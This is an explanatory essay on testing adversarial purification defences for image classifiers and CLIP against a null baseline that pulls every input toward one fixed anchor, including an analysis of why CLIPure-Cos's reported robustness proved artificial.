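# Testing adversarial defences against a baseline that moves every input toward one point

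## What is a null baseline for an adversarial defence?

An adversarial defence is a method for keeping a machine-learning model accurate when someone has altered its inputs to fool it. Researchers usually test a defence by attacking the model with and without it and comparing how often the model answers correctly. A null baseline is a transformation with none of the structure that is supposed to explain the defence's success. Evaluators add a third measurement by running it in place of the defence, under the same conditions, to see how much of the improvement occurs without that structure.

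### Adversarial examples and purification

The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as a modified sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The most familiar case is the image classifier, a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. A change to a picture of a cat can be too faint for people to see and still make the classifier return "truck".

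Let f be a classifier and x a natural image with true label y. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call a second image x′ an adversarial example if it is close to x and f(x′) ≠ y. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker chooses a particular wrong label t beforehand and needs f(x′) = t.

"Close" has to have a number attached, and that number is the perturbation budget, ε. A digital photograph normally stores the brightness of each colour at each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every one of those numbers by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The attacker may touch the whole picture, so long as no single number moves too far. The usual budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet,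 whose larger photographs fall into 1,000 classes. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, takes its models from a public leaderboard that uses these settings. (The leaderboard also has a track with a different kind of budget, which caps the overall length of the change and lets the attacker spend it unevenly across the picture.)

Within the budget, the attacker searches. The standard method needs a loss function L(x, y), a number that gets larger as the classifier's output moves away from the true label. Starting from the original image, the attacker repeats one update:

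x_{i+1} = Proj( x_i + α · normalise(∇L(x_i, y)) )

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which small pixel changes raise the loss fastest, α sets the step size, and Proj moves the result back inside the budget if the step exceeds it. Tramèr and colleagues give 1,000 steps as an example. The formula includes y, so the attacker uses the correct label to search for an input that the model misclassifies.

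Some defences retrain the classifier on adversarial examples. Purification instead transforms the input, or the features the network computes from it, before classification, to remove the perturbation. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, write this as h(g(x′)), where x′ is the adversarial input, g the transformation and h the classifier. Their choices of g included JPEG compression and image quilting, which rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs. More ambitious methods include a model of what clean images look like. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, describe the common objective as maximising log p(x), where p(x) measures how probable x is among clean images, so g makes the input more probable until it resembles a clean image.

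In every design, g does the purification, so a null baseline is easy to set up by replacing g with a trivial function and keeping the classifier unchanged.

### The two accuracies, and what the attacker knows

Papers on robust models mostly report two numbers. One is clean accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs that the model classifies correctly. A defence that transforms every input tends to cause the model to misclassify a few unattacked ones, so we measure how many percentage points clean accuracy drops when the defence is switched on.

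Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under a stated attack. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced a standardised benchmark for robust models, defines a stricter, idealised version as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation the budget allows. Nobody can check every perturbation, because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 values for each. So evaluators run an attack and measure the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. The attack may miss a perturbation that works, so this share is only an upper bound on the idealised figure, and "50% robust accuracy" means little unless the evaluator names the attack.

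Some papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. Papers differ in how they treat inputs that the model got wrong before any attack. Guo and colleagues count a success whenever the attack changes the prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, remark that papers often require a correct prediction on the original input, but not always. The choice matters because a defence can get credit for inputs that the model already got wrong without an attack.

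Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In an oblivious attack, the attacker computes x′ against the undefended model, with no knowledge of the defence. An appendix to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* uses the word in this sense. Guo and colleagues call much the same setting "gray-box", and Carlini and colleagues call it "zero-knowledge". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the adversary constructs after the defence is final and completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. For purification, this means optimising against h(g(x)) and not against h alone. Adaptive attacks matter mainly because an actual attacker can read the paper that describes the defence.

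### What a gain over "no defence" leaves open

Suppose an attack leaves an undefended classifier with 5% robust accuracy, and a purification defence raises it to 45%. The proposed explanation for the 40-point gain relies on a model of clean images: the attack pushed the input away from where clean images lie, and g moved it back. That may well be right, but the comparison shows only that putting g in front of h helped, and there are other possible reasons. The attacker tuned the perturbation to exact pixel values, so perhaps any disturbance would have spoiled it. Perhaps g shifts every input, attacked or not, in much the same direction, and the classifier happens to be harder to fool on the shifted inputs. Or the evaluation code may resize the images on input, and the resizing may have caused the gain.

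Now suppose that a null baseline, a transformation with no model of clean images, reaches 38% on the same inputs. The defence's gain over null, which is its robust accuracy minus the baseline's, is 7 points. The model of clean images could still explain those 7 points, but it is a poor explanation for the other 33, because the null baseline gains them without such a model.

Bunzel makes a related complaint that papers on adversarially trained models (models that learn from attacked images) report the hardened model's clean accuracy but rarely compare it with an ordinary model's. A reader who sees 84% can't tell whether the defence lowered accuracy by two points or ten. Bunzel proposes reporting an ordinary model as the reference. A null baseline provides a similar reference for robust accuracy, by showing how much of a defence's improvement the easy alternative would also have produced, which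 might be most of it.

### The shared-point baseline

The null baseline of most interest here moves every input some way toward one fixed point. Let z be an input, or the features that a network computes from it. The shared-point baseline replaces z by

T(z) = (1 − λ)z + λc

with the same c for every input. The point c is the anchor. The number λ is the pull strength, and it runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 nothing happens. At λ = 1 every input turns into c, and the classifier necessarily returns one label for all of them. In between, each input travels the same fraction of the way to the same place, which shrinks the perturbation and the genuine content of the image together.

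For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, c is a mid-grey image with 0.5 everywhere, and λ is 0.2, then a bright pixel at 0.9 becomes 0.82 and a dark one at 0.1 becomes 0.18. The image loses a fifth of its contrast. An ordinary image editor can do this, and it requires no theory of adversarial robustness.

The transformation T counts as null because it moves every input toward the same point c, without estimating the perturbation or searching for nearby clean images. A purification defence ordinarily uses an input-specific anchor, an estimate of the clean original computed from each image. If T still recovers most of a defence's gain, the input-specific part of the defence was not responsible for most of that gain.

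The natural choice of c depends on where the defence operates. For a defence that edits pixels, c can be a solid grey image, which is the middle of pixel space. Carlini and colleagues point out, in another context, that changing each pixel by up to 0.5 is enough to turn any image solid grey.

For a defence that edits a network's internal features, c can be the mean feature vector of the training set. The evaluator computes it by running the training images through the network and averaging their feature vectors. This mean contains no information about the test image.

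The remaining choice of c uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns images and pieces of text into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. To classify a picture, users embed a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each candidate class and choose the class whose sentence embedding points most nearly in the same direction as the image embedding. Zhang and colleagues also embed the sentence without a class name, "a photo of a.", which *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for models of this kind, calls a null template. One version of CLIPure, a published defence, pulls image embeddings toward the embedding of this template, which can therefore serve as c. CLIP compares only the directions of embeddings, so an evaluator who applies T to them should rescale them to length one, as Zhang and colleagues do in their own method.

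### Other controls, and what each one tests

The shared-point baseline rules out one alternative explanation, or fails to. Others need other controls.

| Control | What the evaluator runs | Alternative explanation, put as a question |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The whole pipeline, with the transformation set to do nothing | Does the pipeline itself change the results? |
| Cheap transformation | JPEG compression, a blur or something similar | Does any disturbance help? |
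| Shared-point baseline | (1 − λ)z + λc, with one c for all inputs | Does any common shift help? |
| Random direction of equal size | A step as long as the defence's own, in a random direction | Does this direction matter? |
| Component removed | The defence without one of its parts | Does this part matter? |
| Defence applied without an attack | The complete defence, on clean inputs | Does the gain depend on the attack? |

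The identity control is worth running because a defence often includes processing steps besides g, such as resizing, converting between file formats, or averaging predictions over several crops. If accuracy under attack rises when those steps run and g returns its input unchanged, the gain should not be attributed to g.

Several simple transformations started out as defences. Guo and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 75 and a reduction of each colour value to 3 bits, among other methods, as protection. Whether JPEG is a defence or a control depends on the claim being made. It is a control when compared with a method that supposedly models the distribution of clean images. A suitable measure is the destruction rate, the fraction of adversarial images that the classifier no longer gets wrong after an arbitrary transformation. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial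 Examples* (2018) adopts this measure from earlier work by Kurakin and colleagues. JPEG and the shared-point baseline are not interchangeable, because what JPEG discards depends on the content of each picture, and JPEG has no direct counterpart for a defence that works on embeddings.

A random perturbation of equal size is a suitable baseline for defences whose claim rests entirely on where they move the input. For example, *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) defends against an attack by adding a perturbation that moves the attacked image away from its initial embedding. But any perturbation of that size might move the image away from where the attacker put it. Adding a random perturbation of the same size tests this directly.

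The most familiar control in the list is removing a component, known in machine learning as an ablation. When one part of a five-part defence is removed, the other four still run, so the experiment measures what that part adds to the rest. It can't show whether the complete defence does better than something trivial, which a null baseline tests.

The last row tests the defence on clean images. If accuracy rises there as well, the method is improving the classifier in general, and calling it "protection against attacks" is misleading. If accuracy rises only under attack, the defence may be removing the perturbation or exploiting it. Exploiting it is plausible because the attacker used the true label to compute the perturbation. *ATAC* (2025), which proposes a defence for CLIP, suggests that its own method does this, using hidden information about the true class in the attack's shift.

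"Null baseline" is a descriptive name for this kind of comparison, not an established term. The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues has no entry for it. In their checklist for evaluating defences, Carlini and colleagues recommend related tests, including ablations and trying random noise of the permitted size as an attack. The noise is a trivial substitute for a real attack, but the checklist includes no test that replaces the defence with a trivial substitute.

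## What does moving every input toward one point do to a classifier?

Moving a network's features toward one shared point shifts the classifier toward some labels and away from others, by the same amount for every input. For features just before the network's last layer, this can be derived in a few lines of algebra. The effect of moving pixels is harder to derive because they pass through the whole nonlinear network, so experiments matter more there.

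### The margin after the pull

Most image classifiers end in a linear layer. It takes a feature vector z and gives each class k the score

s_k(z) = w_k · z + b_k

where w_k is a list of weights and b_k is a fixed number, the bias. The classifier returns the class with the highest score. For two classes i and j, let the margin m(z) be the score of i minus the score of j, so that a positive margin means i beats j.

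Now replace z by T(z) = (1 − λ)z + λc. The two weights in T add up to 1, so the biases come through unchanged, and the margin becomes

m(T(z)) = (1 − λ)m(z) + λm(c)

Class i beats class j when this is above zero. For any λ below 1, dividing by 1 − λ gives the condition

m(z) > −[λ/(1 − λ)] · m(c)

Without the pull, the condition was m(z) > 0. The pull replaces the threshold of zero with a number that doesn't depend on z, so the threshold shifts by the same amount for every input. If the classifier scores i and j equally at the anchor, then m(c) = 0, the threshold stays at zero, and no decision between those two classes changes at any pull strength below 1.

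With many classes, the classifier after the pull returns the class with the highest value of s_k(z) + [λ/(1 − λ)]s_k(c). The second term is a fixed bonus for class k, so adding it to that class's bias in the last layer would give exactly the same predictions without moving the features. This would change ten numbers for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet. The factor λ/(1 − λ) grows quickly with the pull, from about 0.11 at λ = 0.1 to exactly 1 at λ = 0.5 and 9 at λ = 0.9.

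If the attack changes the features from z to z + d, it changes the margin by (w_i − w_j) · d. The pull multiplies both this change and the clean margin m(z) by 1 − λ, so the attack is as strong relative to the clean margin as it was before.

The choice of c alone determines which classes get a bonus. If c is the mean feature vector of the training set, then s_k(c) equals the average score of class k over all training images, because the layer is linear. Classes with higher average scores therefore get a larger bonus.

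### The same result for CLIP

CLIP compares directions and has no biases, so it may not be obvious that the derivation carries over. Zhang and colleagues compare the image embedding with each class's text embedding t_k by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths. If u is the image embedding, and u, c and every t_k have length one, then after the pull

cos(T(u), t_k) = [(1 − λ)u · t_k + λc · t_k] / ‖T(u)‖

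The denominator varies between images, but for any one image it is the same positive number for every class, so it can't affect which class wins. (The one exception is when T(u) has length zero, which requires λ = 0.5 and a c that points exactly away from u.) If m(u) is the cosine similarity with class i minus that with class j, the threshold is still −[λ/(1 − λ)]m(c). Zhang and colleagues average the embeddings of 80 differently worded sentences to get each class embedding, but the average is still one fixed vector per class, so the same threshold formula applies.

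Rescaling embeddings to length one matters because it keeps the threshold shift the same for every image. If an evaluator pulls raw embeddings instead, the threshold becomes −[λ/(1 − λ)]m(c)/‖z‖, and the shift is unintentionally smaller for images with longer embeddings.

When the anchor is the blank sentence "a photo of a.", each class gets a bonus proportional to the similarity between that sentence and the class's own sentence. If "a photo of a dog" has an embedding closer to the blank sentence's than "a photo of a truck" does, the pull favours "dog" over "truck" for every picture.

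### One input rescued and one lost

If λ = 0.5 and m(c) = 0.3, the anchor is slightly on class i's side of the boundary. The new threshold is −0.3, and any input with a margin between −0.3 and 0 switches from j to i.

| Input | Margin before | Margin after | Effect of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image of class i | +0.4 | +0.35 | Correct both times |
| Attacked image of class i | −0.2 | +0.05 | Rescued |
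| Clean image of class j | −0.2 | +0.05 | Lost |
| Attacked image of class i | −0.5 | −0.1 | Wrong both times |

The second and third rows contain the same numbers. A clean picture of class j and an attacked picture of class i can have the same margin, and a transformation that only shifts the threshold must treat them the same way. A defence that actually estimated the perturbation might distinguish them.

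### When the trade still pays

The baseline may rescue many more inputs than it loses, for two reasons. If it lost one input for every one it rescued, it would be harmless and uninteresting.

A strong oblivious attack leaves an undefended classifier very little accuracy to lose. On the 13 datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, undefended CLIP averaged 0.0% robust accuracy at an attack budget of 2/255. Shifting the thresholds, however arbitrarily, therefore can't lower accuracy on those attacked images and may raise it. The losses appear on clean images, so a comparison that uses only attacked images will miss them.

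The other reason is that attacks may push many inputs into the same few wrong classes. Suppose a test set has ten classes of 100 images each, and an attack makes the classifier label all 900 non-frogs "frog". Moving inputs toward an anchor where "frog" scores low and the other nine classes score about equally penalises "frog". If this penalty restores the true label in half of the 900 cases, robust accuracy rises by 45 points. On clean images, the penalty can cause errors only on the real frogs. If 30 of them lose their label, clean accuracy falls by 3 points.

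If the attack instead spreads its wrong labels evenly, only 100 of the 900 non-frogs end up as "frog". The same penalty corrects 50 of them, so the gain shrinks to 5 points, while clean accuracy still falls by 3 points. The anchor and pull strength are the same in both cases. The gain differs because the errors are less concentrated, which depends on the attack and the classifier, not on purification.

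These numbers are invented. Tabulating the true labels against the classifier's labels after an attack would show whether that attack concentrates its errors. Zhang and colleagues follow one attacked photograph in detail, a valley that the classifier labelled "stupa" after the attack, but a single image can't show a pattern across images. The wrong label had an abnormally high similarity score, which suggests a margin too far below zero for a small shift to reverse.

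### A shifted threshold can be real robustness

In some simple models, moving the threshold is the best possible response to an attacker, so the baseline's gains are not always artefacts of a weak attack.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, worked out the optimal classifiers for data in which each class forms a Gaussian cloud, the multi-dimensional version of a bell curve. With two equally common classes, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust, but when one class is more common, the optimal boundary changes under attack, so no classifier is best on both measures.

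For example, suppose the inputs have one feature. Class i makes up 80% of them, with values scattered around +1, and class j makes up the other 20%, with values scattered around −1. Both classes have a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate boundary is at −0.69, on the rare class's side of the midpoint. If an attacker can move each value by up to 0.5, the best boundary is at −1.39, twice as far from the midpoint.

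The shared-point baseline can produce exactly that boundary. Setting c = 0, the midpoint between the two classes, and λ = 0.5 halves every value, so an input at −1.39 moves to the old boundary at −0.69. For these bell curves, robust accuracy rises from 79.2% to 81.4% and clean accuracy falls from 88.8% to 86.3%. The attacker in this calculation knows where the new boundary is, so the 2.2-point gain holds under an adaptive attack. However, robust accuracy on the rare class drops from 42% to 19%.

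In a toy model with two classes, *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) derives an optimal robust linear classifier that gives every feature the same weight and differs from the most accurate classifier only in its intercept, the constant that sets the threshold. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) extends this kind of analysis and finds that the most robust intercept differs from the most accurate one. Moving every input toward one point can likewise change only a linear layer's intercept, and in this setting robustness requires no other change.

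A gain from the baseline may be real, but it isn't evidence of purification, because changing the classifier's biases would have produced the same gain.

### Pulling the pixels

When the pull comes before the whole network, an attacked image x + δ turns into

(1 − λ)x + λc + (1 − λ)δ

At λ = 0.2, a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to 6.4/255, but the picture also fades by a fifth, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

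In *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2023) use a linear model to work out how much shrinking the perturbation would help if the picture stayed intact. The worst perturbation within a budget ε raises or lowers each pixel by ε according to the sign of that pixel's weight, and it shifts the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum runs over every pixel value in the image, so tiny changes can have a large total effect. Scaling the perturbation down reduces the effect in proportion, so a residue of 1 step out of 16 leaves a sixteenth of the effect. Removing the perturbation from half of the picture reduces the effect as much, on average, as halving it everywhere. They conclude that a purifier should aim to remove the whole perturbation.

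In a linear model, the shared-point baseline doesn't get even that proportional benefit, because it weakens the evidence for the true class at the same rate as the perturbation. In a real network, the smaller perturbation may still be enough to change the prediction. Halving an attack of 4/255 leaves 2/255, the budget at which undefended CLIP scored zero. This comparison probably understates the baseline's benefit slightly, because an attack computed for 4/255 and then halved is likely to be weaker than one optimised for 2/255.

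Low contrast by itself removes little of the information in a picture. In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a network trained on CIFAR-100 photographs at half contrast reached 75.13% clean accuracy, against 74.57% for one trained at normal contrast. Robustness mostly rose with contrast, which fits the view that it depends on the strength of the picture relative to the perturbation. However, each network was trained and tested at the same contrast, and a network trained only on ordinary photographs may classify faded ones less accurately.

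### Why a nonlinear network might recover anyway

A deep network doesn't respond in proportion to its input, so shrinking every part of the input equally can shrink the signals inside the network unequally. For example, a unit inside the network might output max(0, a − 0.5), where a is the signal it receives. If an edge in the photograph sends 2.0 to one such unit and the perturbation sends 0.8 to another, the outputs are 1.5 and 0.3. Halving both signals reduces the outputs to 0.5 and 0, because the perturbation's signal is now below the 0.5 threshold while the edge's is still above it.

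But a faint, genuine texture might also produce a value of 0.8, and the pull would erase it along with the perturbation.

Nonlinearity alone doesn't guarantee an effect. If a network has only weights and max(0, a) units, with no biases, multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies all its outputs by the same number. Pulling every image toward black (c = 0) would then leave every prediction unchanged. The recovery depends on fixed thresholds inside the network, which don't shrink when the pixel values do.

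Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio came close to testing the baseline directly in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255 against Inception v3, then changed the contrast or brightness of the results. Lowering contrast moves an image toward a flat one. They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that a change undoes, counting only images the network had classified correctly before the attack. Changing contrast or brightness undid fewer than 5% for two of the three attacks, and fewer than 20% for the third, which steers each image toward the network's least likely label. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80–90% for the attacks that work in many small steps.

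On this evidence, moving every input toward grey is a weak baseline for a defence that edits pixels, so beating it by a wide margin is less impressive than it sounds. The result comes from one network in 2016, though, and a different architecture could respond differently to faded images.

### Blending with other photographs

*Mixup Inference* (Pang, Xu and Zhu, 2019) blends the input with randomly chosen clean images, classifies each blend and averages the predictions. Its λ is the weight kept on the input, so a larger λ means a weaker pull. The random images differ from draw to draw, so this isn't the shared-point baseline. But in a linear classifier, averaging the predictions over many blends gives the same result as one pull toward the mean of the blended-in images.

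They name two mechanisms. The first is that the perturbation shrinks. The input keeps a weight of 0.6, so a perturbation of 8/255 becomes 4.8/255. The second is that the remaining perturbation acts on a different image from the one the attacker designed it for.

This wasn't nearly enough on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. Robust accuracy under an untargeted oblivious attack was only 6.1% to 7.4%, depending on the number of attack steps, while clean accuracy was 81.6%. On a network trained on blended images with correspondingly blended labels, the same procedure raised robust accuracy from 3.1–3.6% to 18.3–26.1%. The shrinkage was the same for both networks, so the better result came from the second network's training, which had taught it to classify blended images.

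An attacker who knows about the blending can also look for perturbations that still work after it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* includes such an attack on the strongest version of the defence, whose underlying network had already been trained on attacked images. Robust accuracy fell from 63.4% under the oblivious attack to 43.9%. The underlying network scored 42.5% without blending, so shrinking the perturbation by 40% added only 1.4 percentage points once the attacker accounted for it.

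### Attacks that barely cross the boundary

How easily a trivial transformation can undo an attack depends heavily on how far the attack goes past the decision boundary. Some attacks, such as DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label and stop there. Others, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated-step method introduced earlier, keep raising the loss until they run out of steps and typically use the whole budget.

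A minimal attack might leave an image with a margin of −0.02, and a loss-maximising attack might leave it at −3. With m(c) = 0.3, the pull corrects the prediction for the first image at any λ above about 0.06. The second needs a λ above 0.91, which will also change most clean predictions.

Liu and colleagues' comparison of defences shows the pattern clearly, although they tested other simple transformations rather than the shared-point baseline. They attacked Inception v3 without knowledge of the defences, using only images the network had classified correctly.

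| Transformation | C&W | DeepFool | PGD | Momentum attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| Random resizing and padding | 37.86% | 25.30% | 3.70% | 1.34% |
| Wavelet denoising and super-resolution | 78.50% | 69.72% | 42.40% | 29.40% |

The figures are robust accuracies, and the momentum attack is a variant of PGD that carries part of each step into the next. Resizing a picture and adding a border uses no knowledge of clean images, yet it raises robust accuracy under C&W from almost zero to nearly 38%. Someone who tested only against C&W or DeepFool could easily mistake this for a promising defence.

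Distance from the boundary is probably only part of the explanation. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, the attack hardest to undo took one full-size step, while attacks with many small steps produced finer perturbations that blur and compression destroyed more easily. Targeted attacks also seem easier to undo. On Pang and colleagues' ordinary network, robust accuracy under a targeted attack was 23.2% to 33.0%, several times the untargeted figure. Perhaps reaching one particular label uses up most of the perturbation the attacker is allowed.

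### Similarity scores rise by themselves

Papers on purification sometimes support their accuracy figures by showing that purification moves the features of attacked images closer to those of clean images. The shared-point baseline produces this effect automatically.

Take a clean feature u and an attacked feature v, both of length one and orthogonal (at right angles), so that their cosine similarity is 0. Choose an anchor c, also of length one, that is orthogonal to both. Move each feature halfway:

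u′ = (u + c)/2 and v′ = (v + c)/2

The dot product of u′ and v′ is 1/4, because only the c · c term is nonzero. Each new vector has a squared length of 1/2, so the cosine similarity rises from 0 to (1/4)/(1/2) = 0.5. The two features now share only the anchor. For pull strength λ, the cosine similarity is λ²/[(1 − λ)² + λ²], which is 0.06 at λ = 0.2 and 0.94 at λ = 0.8.

The pull doesn't change the information the feature carries about the clean image, because anyone who knows λ and c can subtract λc and divide by 1 − λ to recover the attacked feature exactly, perturbation included.

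Comparing the purified feature with an untouched clean one doesn't fully solve the problem. It works in the example above because c is orthogonal to u, but a mean feature vector is usually somewhat similar to most clean features. If c has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with both u and v, moving only v halfway to c raises its similarity to u from 0 to 0.34.

Ordinary distances have the same weakness. The distance between T(u) and T(v) is always 1 − λ times the distance between u and v, so a pull of 0.5 halves the measured damage by definition. Subtracting c from both features before taking the cosine avoids the problem. If both features have undergone the same pull, the cosine is then the same at every λ below 1, so any improvement would have to come from something other than the pull.

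The problem is worst when the measure of success depends on the anchor. In the version of CLIPure that uses cosine similarity, Zhang and colleagues treat an embedding's similarity to the blank sentence as an estimate of how probable the embedding is among clean images. Moving any embedding toward that sentence raises the estimate, which reaches its maximum at λ = 1.

### Full pull strength

As λ approaches 1, the bonuses outweigh more and more of the genuine margins. The classifier gradually stops predicting the classes with the lowest scores at c, until it predicts only the class with the highest score there.

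Because the classifier now gives every input the same label, it looks perfect by some measures. If an attack counts as successful whenever it changes the prediction, which is how Guo and colleagues counted, the success rate is 0%. If the attacker needs a particular label, chosen at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the attack succeeds only when that label is the one the classifier always predicts, about 0.1% of the time. But clean accuracy on a balanced test set is only 0.1% for ImageNet and 10% for CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy equals clean accuracy in both cases.

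Robust accuracy is a much better safeguard than attack success, but it can also favour degenerate classifiers. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three overlapping classes in a row, which make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. Under attack, a classifier that never predicts the middle class does better than the one that is most accurate without an attack. A strong enough pull toward an anchor where the middle class scores low would also stop a classifier from predicting that class.

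Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, cover the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same answer. They split robust error into ordinary errors on clean inputs and boundary error, which covers inputs that the classifier gets right but that an attacker can change enough to get a different answer. A constant classifier has no boundaries, so its boundary error is zero. In their example, inputs are spread evenly along a line, and the true label alternates between two classes in stripes as wide as the attacker's budget. The most accurate classifier makes no errors on clean inputs but gets every input wrong under attack. A classifier that always says "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier has a lower robust error. Photographs under the usual budgets are different, since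 a change of 8/255 doesn't make a cat look like a truck to a person, and a defence can do much better there than a constant answer.

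## How close do published defences come to this baseline?

CLIPure-Cos, the version of CLIPure that uses cosine similarity, comes very close to the baseline. For nearly any photograph, the ten steps of its published algorithm add up to one pull toward a fixed sentence embedding. Other defences resemble the baseline less. MeanSparse uses the same anchor for every input but moves only the features already near it, and several newer defences for CLIP compute a separate anchor from each image.

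### CLIPure-Cos: ten steps that add up to one pull

Zhang and colleagues measure how clean an image embedding is by its similarity to the blank sentence "a photo of a.", and they purify the embedding by raising that similarity. Their algorithm repeatedly scales the embedding to length one and then takes a step in the direction that raises the similarity fastest.

Let u be the image embedding and b the blank sentence's embedding, both of length one, and let q = u · b be their cosine similarity. The gradient of the similarity with respect to u is b − qu, so a step of size η gives

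u + η(b − qu) = (1 − ηq)u + ηb

The result contains only u and b. The next step starts from this result, rescaled, so the embedding never leaves the plane that contains the original image embedding and the blank sentence. (The printed algorithm divides by the squared length when it rescales. This is probably a misprint, because Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a unit vector.)

Zhang and colleagues use a step size η of 30, so the weight on the image, 1 − ηq, is negative whenever q is above 1/30. They found that even the embedding of pure noise has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with most words, well above this threshold. If the weight were still negative at the end, the classifier would tend to choose the labels least similar to the image.

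If θ is the angle between u and b, one step turns the embedding toward b by arctan(η sin θ). For an image with q = 0.2, the embedding starts 78.5° from b. The first step turns it by 88.1°, past b to 9.6° on the far side, where the image has a negative weight. The second step turns it back by 78.7°, to 69.1° on the original side, and the weight is positive again. After ten steps, the embedding is 58.2° from b, still on the original side.

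After the first step, the angle never exceeds about 69°, so the later cosines stay well above 1/30 and each later step flips the weight's sign. If the starting cosine is above 1/30, the first step flips the sign too, and the weight is positive after ten steps. If the starting cosine is between 0 and 1/30, the first step stops short of b, and the nine later flips leave the weight negative. An odd number of steps would also leave an ordinary photograph with a negative weight.

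Once the final angle is known, the equivalent pull strength follows:

| Starting cosine with the blank sentence | Angle from b after ten steps | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 53.7° | 0.39 |
| 0.15 | 57.5° | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 58.2° | 0.29 |
| 0.30 | 57.6° | 0.23 |

CLIPure-Cos is therefore a shared-point baseline whose pull strength varies somewhat between images, depending only on each image's initial similarity to the blank sentence. The fixed class bonuses from the margin derivation also apply to it.

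These results follow from the printed algorithm, and the code may differ from it. Zhang and colleagues tried different numbers of steps and report that robustness improves gradually and then levels off. The printed algorithm would give very low clean accuracy at every odd number of steps, so perhaps they tried only even ones. In an appendix, they also print the update without the rescaling. Without it, the first step would make the embedding about 30 times longer, later steps would barely change its direction, and the image's weight would stay negative. That doesn't fit the 95.6% clean accuracy they report on CIFAR-10, so their code presumably did rescale.

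### Where the 91% came from

In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues reported 91.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255. Undefended CLIP scored 0.0% on both. They used the gradient-based part of AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and described it as the strongest adaptive attack. A pull with λ around 0.3 seems unlikely to produce this robustness, because it only adds class bonuses, which an adaptive attacker can account for.

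In a revised version, Zhang and colleagues trace the result to one software setting. The defence computes gradients of its own during purification, so an adaptive attacker has to differentiate through those gradient steps. This requires a record that the software they used doesn't keep by default. They left the default on, so the attack ran without that record, and they now call CLIPure-Cos's robustness scores under these attacks "entirely artificial".

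They then ran Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that worsen the classifier's scores. On 13 datasets at a budget of 8/255, CLIPure-Cos averaged 3.56% robust accuracy, and undefended CLIP 3.61%. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a different purification method, independently reruns AutoAttack with the gradients kept. On CIFAR-10, CLIPure-Cos fell from 91.1% to 0.0%, and CLIPure-Diff, the version that uses a generative model, from 88.0% to 0.0%.

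The revised version needs careful reading, because its abstract still contains the old figures and one table still gives CLIPure-Cos 93.5% under another adaptive attack. In the Square Attack comparison, two adversarially trained versions of CLIP have the same clean accuracies as CLIPure-Cos, to two decimal places, on all 13 datasets. Their average here is 73.45%, but earlier in the same paper they averaged 61.1% and 54.2% on clean images. Someone probably loaded the wrong weights, so the comparison with those two models is invalid. The finding about CLIPure-Cos still seems reliable, given the rerun in *TARO*.

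In that experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 512 images per dataset, and switching on CLIPure-Cos never changed the number of correct answers on clean images by more than one for any dataset. They attribute this to the embedding swinging back toward its starting direction. The calculation above only partly supports that, since an image that starts at 78.5° ends about 20° away from where it began. A better explanation is that sentences like "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a truck" are about equally similar to "a photo of a.", so the pull raises every class's score by nearly the same amount and few decisions change. If so, the pull should have little effect on clean accuracy or robustness, which is what Zhang and colleagues found once they used an attack that worked.

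The paper's ablations varied the step size, the number of steps, the attack budget and the underlying model, but all of them kept the blank sentence as the anchor, with its embedding averaged over 80 wordings. None used an unrelated sentence, a random vector or the mean image embedding instead. Any of these would have tested the claim that this particular sentence indicates where clean images lie.

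The plain shared-point baseline would have been even more useful, because it would have revealed a problem with the attack. It is one line of arithmetic with no gradient steps, so the same AutoAttack run would have worked against it and probably reduced its accuracy to near zero. CLIPure-Cos would then have beaten this null baseline by about 90 points. The two transformations change an embedding in nearly the same way, so a gap that large could only have come from the attack, though someone who didn't know the algebra might have taken it as strong evidence for the method.

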